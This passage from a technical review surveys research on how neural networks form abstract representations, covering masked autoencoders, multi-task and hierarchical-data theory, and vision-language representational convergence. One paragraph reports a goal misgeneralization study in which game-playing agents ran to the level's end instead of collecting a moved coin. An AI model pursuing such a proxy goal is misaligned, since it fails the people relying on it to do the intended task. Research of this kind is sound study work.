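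The Pixio model has a deeper decoder, hides larger blocks of each image, uses several summary tokens and learns from two billion web images. It has fewer parameters than the DINOv3 model used for comparison. With frozen encoders and simple linear readouts, Pixio's error in estimating indoor depth was 0.366 metres against DINOv3's 0.559, and the two were about equal at labelling each patch with a category. Pixio also did better on average at controlling simulated robots. It was clearly worse than DINOv3 at classifying ImageNet images with a linear probe, but DINOv3's training data included ImageNet images and, by design, none were added to Pixio's.

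*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) still describes pixel prediction as typically producing less abstract features. This is true of category information that a linear probe can read from the final layer, but less true of depth, or of information elsewhere in the network. In the binding tests, for example, masked autoencoders did badly on layer outputs but well in their best attention heads.

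Filling in hidden content can produce abstract codes when the targets are not pixels. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained three-block transformers on small boards of symbols. Each board had a uniform background and one or more objects, which were fixed arrangements of symbols, as a face is an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. The networks were trained to predict hidden symbols, without labels for the objects. In the intermediate layers, the codes for symbols with related roles in the boards moved close together, even when the symbols themselves differed, and altering these codes changed what the network filled in. The loss gives no extra weight to conspicuous symbols, so this task lacks the bias towards high-variance detail that Balestriero and LeCun describe, but the boards are also far simpler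 than photographs.

### Many tasks that share hidden variables

Training a network on a single classification task does little to make it keep information beyond the answer. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied what happens when one network has to perform many tasks. Each input depended on five hidden variables, comparable to a fruit's colour, firmness or size. A first network scrambled these variables into a code with close to 200 dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units were active at a time. The code preserved nearly all the information, but a classifier trained on one half of the range of inputs failed on the other half.

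A second network received the scrambled code and learned P yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the space of hidden variables with a random flat boundary. One task, for example, might be to decide whether twice the firmness minus the colour was above zero. After training, Johnston and Fusi tested the layer just before the output. They trained a linear classifier for a new task on half of the range and tested it on the other half, a form of cross-condition generalisation. They did the same with a linear regression that predicted a variable's actual value. The regression is a stricter test because the network had been trained only on which side of each boundary an input fell.

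With one or two tasks, the network kept little information beyond the answers and failed both tests. Both scores rose steeply as the number of tasks passed the number of hidden variables. With 8 tasks, the classifier was more than 90% accurate in the half it was not trained on, and with 9, the regression explained more than 80% of the variance. A network trained on 10 tasks could also learn a new task from almost as few examples as if it had received the five hidden variables directly.

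Johnston and Fusi explain this with a simplified network whose error is

L(x) = ½ Σᵢ [sign(aᵢ · x) − wᵢ · r(x)]²,

where x is the list of hidden variables, aᵢ sets the boundary for task i, r(x) is the layer's activations and wᵢ is the readout for that task. The error is smallest when r(x) is a linear transformation of the correct answers. If there are a hundred tasks but only two hidden variables, the answers are heavily correlated, because all of them depend on the same two numbers. The correct answers then vary mainly along about two dimensions, or min(P, D) for P tasks and D variables, and training strengthens the part of the representation that has this structure. One simple code can serve every task.

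The same reasoning predicts that abstract representations should not appear when the tasks are unrelated, and in Johnston and Fusi's test they did not. They divided the space of hidden variables into a grid and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. The answers to one such task barely help predict the answers to another, so no small code works for all of them. Mixing these grid tasks with tasks that have flat boundaries was much less damaging. A network that learned 15 flat-boundary tasks kept strongly abstract codes even with 45 grid tasks added.

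Johnston and Fusi found the other failure in a separate experiment, where they replaced the scrambled code with inputs computed by random smooth functions of the hidden variables. When these functions folded the variables very tightly, the classifier still generalized to the untrained half, but the regression fell to chance. They suggest that the variables may need to be linearly readable from the input before training on many tasks can make their representation abstract.

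A repeat of the experiment used pictures of chairs and simple shapes that varied in position and in rotation or size. A network already trained on ImageNet processed the pictures first, but its features did not generalize well. After training on many tasks, the features did generalize well, with high scores for the classifier and moderately high scores for the regression. They generalized only partly to types of chair that were absent from the multi-task training. Reinforcement learning, where the network received rewards instead of correct answers, also produced abstract representations after about ten tasks.

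This is unusually clean evidence that the choice of tasks can cause abstraction, since only the number and type of task changed. But it depends on the generous assumption that tasks are simple functions of a few shared variables. The experimenters built their tasks this way, and the network recovered those variables. They did not test whether the tasks that people or large models actually learn have this structure.

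### Varied data

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined agents that play CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. They trained the same network on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Agents trained on few levels largely memorised them, played badly on new ones and had fewer features that the researchers could interpret. Agents trained on many levels could handle new ones and had more features for recognisable things such as coins, enemies and obstacles. The researchers proposed a "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features appear at a given level of abstraction when the training data is diverse enough at that level. People judged which features were interpretable, so the measure was partly subjective, but the number of training levels was the only thing the researchers varied.

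*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same game, shows why the phrase "at that level" matters. The researchers trained agents on levels whose layout varied but whose coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Thousands of different layouts had given the agents no reason to distinguish the coin from the far end, because the two were always in the same place.

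More varied training data improves image models on some measures and worsens them on others. Yang and colleagues trained versions of Pixio on different collections, showing each version five billion images, counting repeats. The version trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures matched ImageNet photographs to others of the same category with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the version trained on two billion web images. The web version was better at labelling patches and at estimating depth (an error of 0.321 metres against 0.395). Training on ImageNet probably suits a network to ImageNet's categories, so accuracy on those categories is a poor measure of how general its features are.

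### Training that imitates infant vision

Babies' vision is blurred and washed out at first, while networks are usually trained on sharp pictures from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, built a training schedule from measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. The training pictures start out blurry, low in colour and without faint contrasts, and gradually become normal. All tests use normal pictures.

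In a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images, the schedule raised shape bias on cue-conflict pictures from 0.34 to as much as 0.90, which is within the human range, with some trade-off in accuracy. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than standard training (65.0% against 63.0%), while a middle version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy.

As a control, Lu and colleagues kept the same mixture of degraded pictures but shuffled the order. Shape bias was lower, so the sequence matters as well as the variety. They also tested parts of the schedule separately, and contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while blur alone gave only 0.41. They explain that strong contrasts mostly belong to an object's overall structure and faint ones to its texture, so removing the faint ones early forces the network to learn structure first.

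Shape bias is a weak measure because it can rise when a network just gets worse at using texture, and Lu and colleagues chose their three versions partly by shape bias. A more informative test uses scenes whose elements form a larger shape, such as buildings and trees that together outline an animal. A network trained on the schedule identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of these scenes, compared with 8.7% for standard training and 17.1% for the best vision transformer tested. The network still missed most of the shapes, although people find them easily.

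Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, applied a similar idea without labels, using videos that circle around single objects. They trained networks on frames that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and rewarded them for giving similar representations to neighbouring frames, which usually show the same object from a slightly different angle. Networks that started with this schedule and then switched to ordinary self-supervised training recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given ordinary training throughout. The experiments were small, with ten kinds of object in the main set of videos, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold in models trained on billions of images.

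### Learning from several viewpoints

Neighbouring frames give indirect evidence of an object's three-dimensional shape, but some networks learn that shape much more directly. Bonnen and colleagues tested VGGT, a transformer that takes several photographs of one scene and learns to predict how far away each point is and where each camera stood. Nothing in its design or training objective refers to objects.

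Their test is to pick the odd one out of three pictures, two showing one object from different angles and one showing a different object. Some of the objects are chairs and tables and others are meaningless shapes, so knowing categories is little help. VGGT had no training on the task. The researchers fed it the pictures in pairs and used VGGT's estimate of how reliable its depth predictions were, expecting two views of one object to fit together better than views of two objects. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0, people 78.9 and DINOv2-Large 28.5. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant.

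DINOv2-Large is also the first stage of VGGT, so the extra ability must come from what VGGT adds. From one added layer to the next, representations of the two matching views became more similar, and those of different objects became less similar. This kind of abstraction separates an object's form from the viewing angle without assigning the object to a category.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the training objective, because VGGT's layers can compare two pictures patch by patch, while DINOv2 processed each picture alone and the researchers compared the results afterwards. A fairer control would give a network the same layers and the same pairs of pictures but a different training target.

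### Building concepts into the architecture

In all of these networks, any concept that forms is spread through the activations, and researchers have to search for it. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, which stores each concept separately as a list of 20 numbers. One module converts the list into control signals that gate the layers of a second module, which outputs yes or no for whether a picture shows the concept. Given the list for "apple", the network detects apples, and changing the list makes the same weights detect something else. Training alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the lists. On the 1,000 ImageNet categories, accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing.

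The separate lists allow one network to pass a concept to another. Guo and colleagues trained a "teacher" on 100 categories and a "student" on 99 of them. They also trained a small network to translate the teacher's lists into the student's, then used it to send the student the list for the missing category. Across 100 such pairs, students were 72.9% accurate at judging pictures of a category they had never learned, without any change to their weights.

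Replacing the learned concept lists with fixed random ones lowered accuracy by only about two points in CATS Net's standard three-layer design, so a large enough network can attach a category to almost any label. Learning the lists mattered much more in a one-layer version, where it raised accuracy from 79.3% to 95.4%. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet also turns the pixels into features before CATS Net receives them, so much of the abstraction happens before the concept lists are used. The architecture adds a compact code for selecting among existing features and sharing the selection.

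## Why would training a deep network produce abstraction at all?

The usual training objectives reward a network for predicting the right label, reproducing the right pixels or giving matching outputs for two crops of the same image. None rewards abstraction directly, so it must come from the way training solves these tasks. To find out why, theorists have studied networks and data simple enough to solve mathematically, then checked whether larger networks behave the same way.

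### Signal and interaction

*How are linear representations learned?* gives an exact account of how the abstraction score, which measures how nearly parallel a concept's directions are in two contexts, changes during training. The data have two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and colour. Any code for the four combinations is a sum of a constant, a part that depends only on shape, a part that depends only on colour, and a part that depends on the combination. For the concept of shape, the shape part is the signal mode and the combination part is the interaction mode. If their strengths are λ_S and λ_SC, then

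ν = λ_SC / λ_S and α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν),

so a weaker interaction means a higher score. In the earlier code with activations of ±1, ±1 and ±e, ν is e².

The raw inputs have a ratio νₓ, and the training targets have a ratio ν_y. ν_y is 0 if the network has one output for shape and another for colour, and above 0 if it must also output a combination of the two, such as whether the picture shows either a red square or a blue circle.

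The simplest version of the theory has one hidden layer and no non-linear function. It assumes that the output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden layer, and that the four parts of the inputs and targets are at right angles to one another. Each mode then grows independently:

dλ/dt = 2γ λ λₓ λ_y / (1 + γλ)²,

where λ is the mode's strength in the hidden layer, λₓ and λ_y are its strengths in the inputs and targets, and a larger γ means a weaker penalty on large output weights. While λ is small, it grows exponentially, and a mode that is strong in both inputs and targets pulls ahead. Once λ is large, the denominator slows the growth, and λ becomes proportional to √(λₓλ_y). The ratio between the two modes therefore settles at √(νₓν_y), which gives a final score of

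α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Suppose νₓ = 4 and ν_y = 0.04. The inputs have a score of −0.6, because the interaction is four times as strong as the signal, and the targets have a score of 0.92. The square root of 4 × 0.04 is 0.4, so the hidden layer ends with a score of 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43. Training has made the hidden layer much more abstract than the inputs, but less abstract than the targets.

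If ν_y = 0, the final score is 1 whatever the inputs look like. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) had already shown that, for any number of concepts, the last layer is perfectly abstract when the error is at its minimum. The newer theory also covers less tidy targets, such as those of a language model, which can contain a good deal of interaction because the next word in a text is partly a matter of chance.

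### The effect of depth

With L hidden layers, the final score of the last one satisfies

arctanh α = (arctanh αₓ + L · arctanh α_y) / (L + 1),

where αₓ and α_y are the scores of the inputs and targets. The function arctanh stretches the scale from −1 to 1 so that its ends lie infinitely far away. The inputs count once in this average and the targets count L times, so a deeper network ends up closer to its targets. In the example, arctanh αₓ is −0.69 and arctanh α_y is 1.61. One hidden layer gives an average of 0.46, which is the score of 0.43 again. Five give 1.23, a score of 0.84. More layers would bring the score closer to 0.92 but never above it. If the inputs were more abstract than the targets, depth would lower the score.

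If we also assume that all layers contribute equally to the growth of each mode, the arctanh of the score changes by the same amount at each layer, from the inputs to the last layer. The five layers in the example have scores of −0.30, 0.07, 0.43, 0.69 and 0.84.

Equal steps would explain why abstraction rises gradually with depth, but they would also rule out a peak in the middle of the network. Grouping by meaning peaked in the middle layers of iGPT, as did the sharing of features between languages in Anthropic's models. These results don't refute the law, because they use different measures from the abstraction score, but they suggest that it fits a classifier better than a network whose last layers have to rebuild pixels or words.

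### Starting small

Smaller initial weights make the score peak higher during training but don't change its final value. In the example with one hidden layer, the interaction initially grows at νₓν_y = 0.16 times the signal's rate. If both modes start equally strong and the signal grows tenfold before it slows down, the interaction grows by a factor of 10^0.16 ≈ 1.4, and the score reaches about 0.75. If the weights start smaller and the signal grows a hundredfold, the interaction only doubles, and the score reaches about 0.96. In both cases, the interaction then catches up and the score falls towards 0.43.

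With very small initial weights, the score stays close to 1 for a long time, and this period grows without limit as the weights shrink. A real training run may therefore stop before the decline begins. With very large weights, the score never exceeds its final value. Theorists call this the lazy regime because the hidden layers change little during training.

### What non-linear functions do to the score

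The proof in *How are linear representations learned?* that non-linear functions generally lower a positive score covers an S-shaped function called erf and the ReLU family, which includes max(0, z). Each multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1. The loss comes from the way these functions change the similarity between images. With one image per class, the score is

α = (k₁ − k₀) / (k₂ − k₁′),

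where each k is the average product of two images' activations. The images share only their shape for k₁, only their colour for k₁′ and neither for k₀, and k₂ compares an image with itself.

If the four images lie at the corners of a square, the products are k₂ = 1, k₁ = k₁′ = 0 and k₀ = −1, and the score is 1. After a wide ReLU layer with random weights, the products become k₂ = 0.5, k₁ = k₁′ = 0.159 and k₀ = 0, and the score drops to 0.159/0.341 ≈ 0.47. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it loses much of the difference between images with nothing in common and images that share only a shape. The S-shaped function treats positive and negative numbers alike and leaves the score at 1 here.

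Even with perfect targets (ν_y = 0), training a ReLU network with one hidden layer brings the score to 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. For νₓ = 4, the paper's formula gives about −0.08 even before ReLU is applied, whereas a linear network would reach 1. This seriously limits the simple law, since most image networks use ReLU or something similar. In such networks, the structure of the inputs matters more than the linear theory implies.

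### Tests in real networks and in monkeys

The closest tests use small residual networks trained on rendered pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, with 20 networks for each setting. Larger initial weights led to a lower peak score. Networks with more blocks, from two to eight, ended with higher scores, and within the eight-block networks the score rose from block to block. The theory correctly predicted the direction of these effects, even though the networks break several of its assumptions, but the tests didn't check its quantitative predictions.

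DINOv3's score for shape rises with depth, but this is weaker support because DINOv3 was not trained on shape and colour labels, and nobody has measured ν_y for the targets it was trained on.

In Gemma 4, removing the last block's non-linear function raised the average score for the 18 translation concepts only from 0.207 to 0.242. Before the change, probes trained on half the word pairs were already 94.4% accurate on the other half. The score can be low even when the probes are accurate because here it compares individual word pairs without averaging them first. Anything specific to a pair such as "dog" and "perro" therefore lowers the score, while a probe can average over 40 pairs.

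The macaque recordings compare boats, tables, fruits and animals, using 88 recording sites each from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. The scores for naturalness and limbs both rose by about 0.68 from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. A limb classifier trained on one pair of categories and tested on the other was 59.9% accurate in the inferior temporal cortex and 37.1% in V4, compared with 50% for guessing. For naturalness, the figures were 65.5% and 38.9%. The concepts therefore generalize only modestly between category pairs in the inferior temporal cortex, and their directions tend to reverse in V4. The rise in scores fits the depth law, but many other theories of vision also predict more general codes in later areas.

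### Data built as a hierarchy

The exact theory takes its two concepts as given and doesn't cover parts and wholes. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* starts from the structure of the data instead. Its Random Hierarchy Model generates artificial "images" from a class label. Each label can turn into any of m strings of s high-level features, each of those features can turn into any of m strings of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The result is a string of d = s^L visible features. Strings with the same parent are synonyms because swapping them doesn't change the class, just as a mug can have a round handle or a square one. The rules are random but fixed, and no string has two possible parents.

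With n_c classes, the number of different images is

P_max = n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)),

and networks with one hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of them to learn the task. Networks deeper than the hierarchy needed only about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L.

For 10 classes, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, there are about 21 million possible images, and a deep network needs about 5,120 of them for training. A fourth level raises these numbers to about 350 trillion and 40,960. The experiments with shallow networks used only two levels, so estimates of how many training images they need at greater depths are extrapolations.

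A deep network needs fewer training examples if it finds synonyms. Two synonymous strings occur equally often with every class, so a network can identify them from their correlations with the label. The frequencies of strings that are not synonyms differ by about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2) relative to the average, where v is the number of distinct features at each level. Random error in a training set of P images is about (P/(n_c·mv))^(−1/2). The differences become detectable when the two quantities are equal, at P = n_c·m^L. Once the network gives synonyms the same activations, each string acts as a single symbol, the input is s times shorter, and the network can repeat the process one level up.

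The trained networks' activations stopped changing when the researchers swapped synonyms, at the same training-set size at which the networks learned the task. Swaps at the lowest level of the hierarchy stopped affecting activations from the second layer onward, swaps at the next level from the third layer onward, and so on. This invariance is a form of abstraction, and it follows the hierarchy of the data.

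Depth alone didn't produce abstraction. With rules that removed the correlations between low-level features and classes, deep networks performed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible images. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed impractically many examples.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), Ren, Dandi and colleagues have since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such data from roughly m^L examples. The proof assumes that the network's layout matches the hierarchy in advance and that its layers are trained one at a time, although people usually train all layers together. It doesn't cover the claim that shallow networks fail, which is still supported only by experiments and informal arguments. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for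 residual networks, also trained layer by layer.

### Predicting pixels or predicting representations

The same artificial data help explain why methods such as I-JEPA can learn abstract features more efficiently than masked autoencoders. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, compare networks that predict masked visible features with networks that predict their own representations of the masked part. A high-level feature is many rules away from any one visible feature, and each rule weakens their correlation enough that the network needs m times as many examples to detect it. Learning all the levels below the class label from visible features takes about v·m^(L+1) examples.

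A network that predicts its own representations can use each level it has learned as the target for learning the next. The distance is then three rules at every level, so about v·m³ examples are enough however deep the hierarchy is. With v = 16, m = 8 and L = 4, that is 8,192 examples instead of 524,288. Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering algorithm. They then trained data2vec, a method in which a student network predicts a teacher's activations at hidden positions, and found that the number of examples it needed grew roughly as m^2.8. For ordinary transformers of the same size that predicted the hidden symbols, the number followed the steeper law.

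This argument is independent of Balestriero and LeCun's point about high-variance detail, because the artificial data have no such detail. It also concerns only the number of examples, and Korchinski and colleagues expect both methods to learn the same representations if the training set is large enough. That may partly explain why Pixio did so well with two billion images.

### Do photographs have this structure?

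*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* estimates that learning CIFAR-10 should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is close to what real networks need. But the estimate assumes three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, and nobody can count either number in a photograph. With five levels, the same formula gives 31,000 to 7.6 million examples.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) describe a better test in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*. They added noise to ImageNet photographs and used a diffusion model to remove it. For hierarchical data, the theory predicts that the class should change abruptly at a certain noise level, while low-level features should change smoothly, so that some of them survive in an image of a different class. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears.

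They measured this on 10,000 photographs by comparing a ConvNeXt classifier's activations before and after. About halfway along the noise schedule, similarity dropped sharply in the final outputs but declined gradually in the early layers. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar. Simpler models of data that treat each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points don't reproduce this pattern. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds that models with only pairwise correlations predict that networks learn image-wide structure first, whereas the hierarchy predicts the local-to-global order that the thesis reports.

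This is good evidence that photographs reuse low-level features across classes, but less direct evidence for a hierarchy of several levels, because Sclocchi and colleagues used ConvNeXt's layers to stand for the levels. Photographs also don't follow the model's rules, since their parts vary in position and hide one another, and the same ellipse can be the rim of a mug or the edge of a plate.

### The argument for breadth

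Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, argue that a deep network also needs broad data. In their analogy, naturalists who know the animals of one continent discover another. They need a new broad distinction to organise the larger collection, and if their memory is limited, they have to give up some fine distinctions.

They formalise this with renormalisation, a method from physics that repeatedly blurs out small-scale detail and rescales what is left to its original size. Whatever stays the same after every round can't depend on the detail. Here a representation is a probability distribution over strings of yes-or-no features, ordered from broad to fine. One round has three steps:

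1. Add a new broad feature that is on half the time, independently of the others.
2. Shift some probability to the state in which every feature is off, so that describing an item takes as much information on average as before.
3. Drop the finest feature.

Repeating this leads to the same distribution from any starting point. It is closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model,

h(s) = e^(−g·m(s)) / Z,

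where m(s) is the position of the finest feature that is on in state s, g sets how quickly probability falls with detail, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With three features and g = 1, all features are off 54% of the time and only the broadest is on 20% of the time. The two states whose finest active feature is the second have a probability of 7.4% each, and the four in which the third is on have 2.7% each.

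Orientale Caputo and colleagues measure abstraction by how far a layer's distribution is from this model. The measure does not depend on what the features represent, so it differs from all four usual senses of "abstract". A layer could match the model perfectly without having a feature for any recognisable object.

In tests on autoencoders that compress small pictures into 12 yes-or-no features, the distance from the model fell as the networks got deeper and as the training data broadened from the handwritten digit 2 to all digits, then letters, then clothing. In six-layer networks trained on the broadest data, the ten most common states were also the ten most probable under the model.

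The results were less consistent in deep belief networks, an older design that learns one layer at a time. Depth and breadth generally brought the layers closer to the model, but at a fixed depth the distance first fell and then rose as the data became broader. Adding photographs to the training data of one of these networks made its representation collapse, which the researchers attribute to its limited capacity. Broader datasets usually contained more pictures too, so part of the effect may come from quantity, although for these networks the set of 2s was enlarged with shifted and rotated copies to match the size of the full set of digits. The experiments also don't show that layers closer to the model are more useful.

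### Where the accounts meet

In each account, depth helps only under some condition. The exact theory requires targets that are more abstract than the inputs, the Random Hierarchy Model requires low-level features that correlate with what the network predicts, and the renormalisation argument requires broad data. In the first two, networks also have to change their hidden layers substantially, since lazy training limits the abstraction score in one and prevents efficient learning in the other. Together, the accounts make it plausible that abstraction is an easy solution to many ordinary tasks, and that training therefore produces it without any special reward.

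However, they explain different properties. A network could treat all synonyms alike and still encode shape in different directions for red and blue objects, which would give it perfect invariance and a poor abstraction score. None of these papers measures both properties in one network.

The exact theory has been linked most closely to large models, but its formulas for depth apply only to linear networks, and it doesn't model attention. The Random Hierarchy Model describes real learning algorithms, including transformers, but on data much neater than photographs. The breadth argument is the furthest from current practice, because its evidence comes only from small networks and mostly from pictures of characters and clothes.

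## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

If abstract codes are an easy solution to many ordinary tasks, separately trained networks should often find the same ones. Agreement between two image networks is weak evidence of this, because both might be tracking the same colours and edges. Agreement between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text is stronger evidence, because a photograph of a mug shares no colours or edges with the caption "a white mug on a desk". If both networks place the mug near a teacup and far from a tractor, they probably both represent something about mugs.

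### A shared world behind pictures and words

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and captions are shadows of the same objects.

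Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised network that learns which observations tend to occur together. After training, the dot product of two items' activations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. Suppose mugs appear in 5% of scenes, desks in 10% and both together in 2%. Chance alone would put them together in 0.5% of scenes, so the PMI is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same in photographs and in text, and both networks learn the same similarities.

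Huh and colleagues accept that the one-to-one assumption fails for real data. For example, a sentence cannot fully convey a solar eclipse, and a photograph cannot convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information shared by two kinds of data limits how closely networks trained on them can agree.

They also tested the idea on colours. They built one map of colours from how often pixel colours occur close together in small photographs, and two others from language models' codes for colour words. All three resembled the layout of colours in human perception. Colour is a low-level feature, though, so this supports the idea of a shared world but doesn't show that the shared codes are abstract.

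### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks' activations have different lengths and no common coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compare lists of neighbours instead. They take n images with captions. For item i, A(i) is the set of k images closest to image i in the vision model, and B(i) is the set of k captions closest to caption i in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

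Here is an example with k = 2:

| Item | Closest images | Closest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | teacup, vase | teacup, coffee pot | 0.5 |
| Wolf | fox, Samoyed | Samoyed, fox | 1 |
| Tractor | bus, fire engine | plough, barn | 0 |

The average over these three items is 0.5. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and k = 10, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. They computed the score for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

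The best-matched pair of networks scored only 0.16, meaning they shared about one neighbour in six. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference between the networks.

### How much agreement chance produces

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger networks can look more alike without being more alike. One cause is width, the number of activations per layer. It mainly affects measures that compare all the similarities between items, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA):

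CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²),

where Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the similarities of items i and j in the two networks, after centring. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average value when the pairing of images and captions is random as √(d_A d_B)/(n − 1), where d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two layers use. With 1,024 items and effective dimensions of 100 and 400, chance alone gives about 0.20. If a larger language model uses 900 dimensions instead of 400, chance gives 0.29.

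The other cause is depth. Comparing each layer of a 24-layer vision model with each layer of a 32-layer language model gives 768 scores, and the highest of that many scores tends to be high even if all of them are noise.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image gets a random one, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give a threshold τ that unrelated networks would exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

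s_cal = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

If a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375, both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the large model has no advantage after calibration.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85, because that score's chance level depends on k and n rather than on width. A version of CKA that is sensitive to the exact distances between close neighbours showed no agreement between the models after calibration.

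Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. The Platonic hypothesis is stronger and implies this one. Agreement about which items are neighbors may be enough for networks to share categories, since two networks can both place mugs beside teacups while disagreeing about how far apart they are. However, it wouldn't show that a concept carries over to new contexts, because that depends on the directions between items.

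### Agreement on kinds, disagreement on detail

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that 1,024 items are too few to test for anything but coarse agreement. In a small collection, two networks may both pick the same car as a photograph's nearest neighbour because there is no other car. With millions of items, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption naming the same make of car, so their choices wouldn't match even though both are sensible.

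They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in a larger collection. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, with k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, though one of those pairs was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, where high agreement is not surprising. A score of 0.008 means very little agreement on the closest neighbours, although it is still thousands of times higher than chance, which is below one in a million.

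The score was stable when the neighbourhoods grew with the collection, always containing the nearest 1% of items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

A further experiment used ImageNet photographs with machine-written captions to compare how two networks rank the distances between all pairs of items. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words, so incomplete captions can't explain the whole gap. Within single categories, relative agreement was 77–85%, which doesn't fully fit the idea that the models disagree mostly about fine detail.

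Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the link with capability continues in newer models. They tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia items and extended the trend line from the older ones. When capability was measured with GSM8K, ARC Challenge (science questions), MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) or LogiQA2 (logical reasoning), the line did worse for models that had overtaken Llama-3-70B than guessing those models' average score. The trend partly continued with HellaSwag and a measure of text prediction.

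### Better captions bring back part of the trend

Wikipedia captions often describe little of what is in the picture; one might give a person's name and a date. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with other captions, using DINOv3 and 21 language models, many of them recent. They correlated each language model's neighbour score with its benchmark results.

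| Captions | Benchmark | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | MMLU | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | MMLU | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | MMLU | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of their length | MMLU | 0.59 |
| DOCCI, full length | ARC Challenge | 0.73 |
| DOCCI, full length | GSM8K | not significant |

The shortened captions did almost as well as the full ones, so content seems to matter more than length. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC Challenge require knowledge about the world that images also contain, whereas GSM8K mostly requires arithmetic. With only 21 models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 is uncertain, and a correlation can't show that agreement with vision makes a language model more capable.

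These results are compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main finding. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and k = 10, so they measured agreement on categories. Better language models can match vision models more closely at that level and still represent the details differently.

In the study, a vision model and a text model reached agreement scores just above 0.3 on the clean captions of COCO and DOCCI, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also compared CLIP's image codes with its text codes, and did the same for SigLIP 2. Both scored below 0.3, even though both models learned to match images with captions. Matching requires each image to be near its own caption, but it doesn't require the rest of the neighbours to agree.

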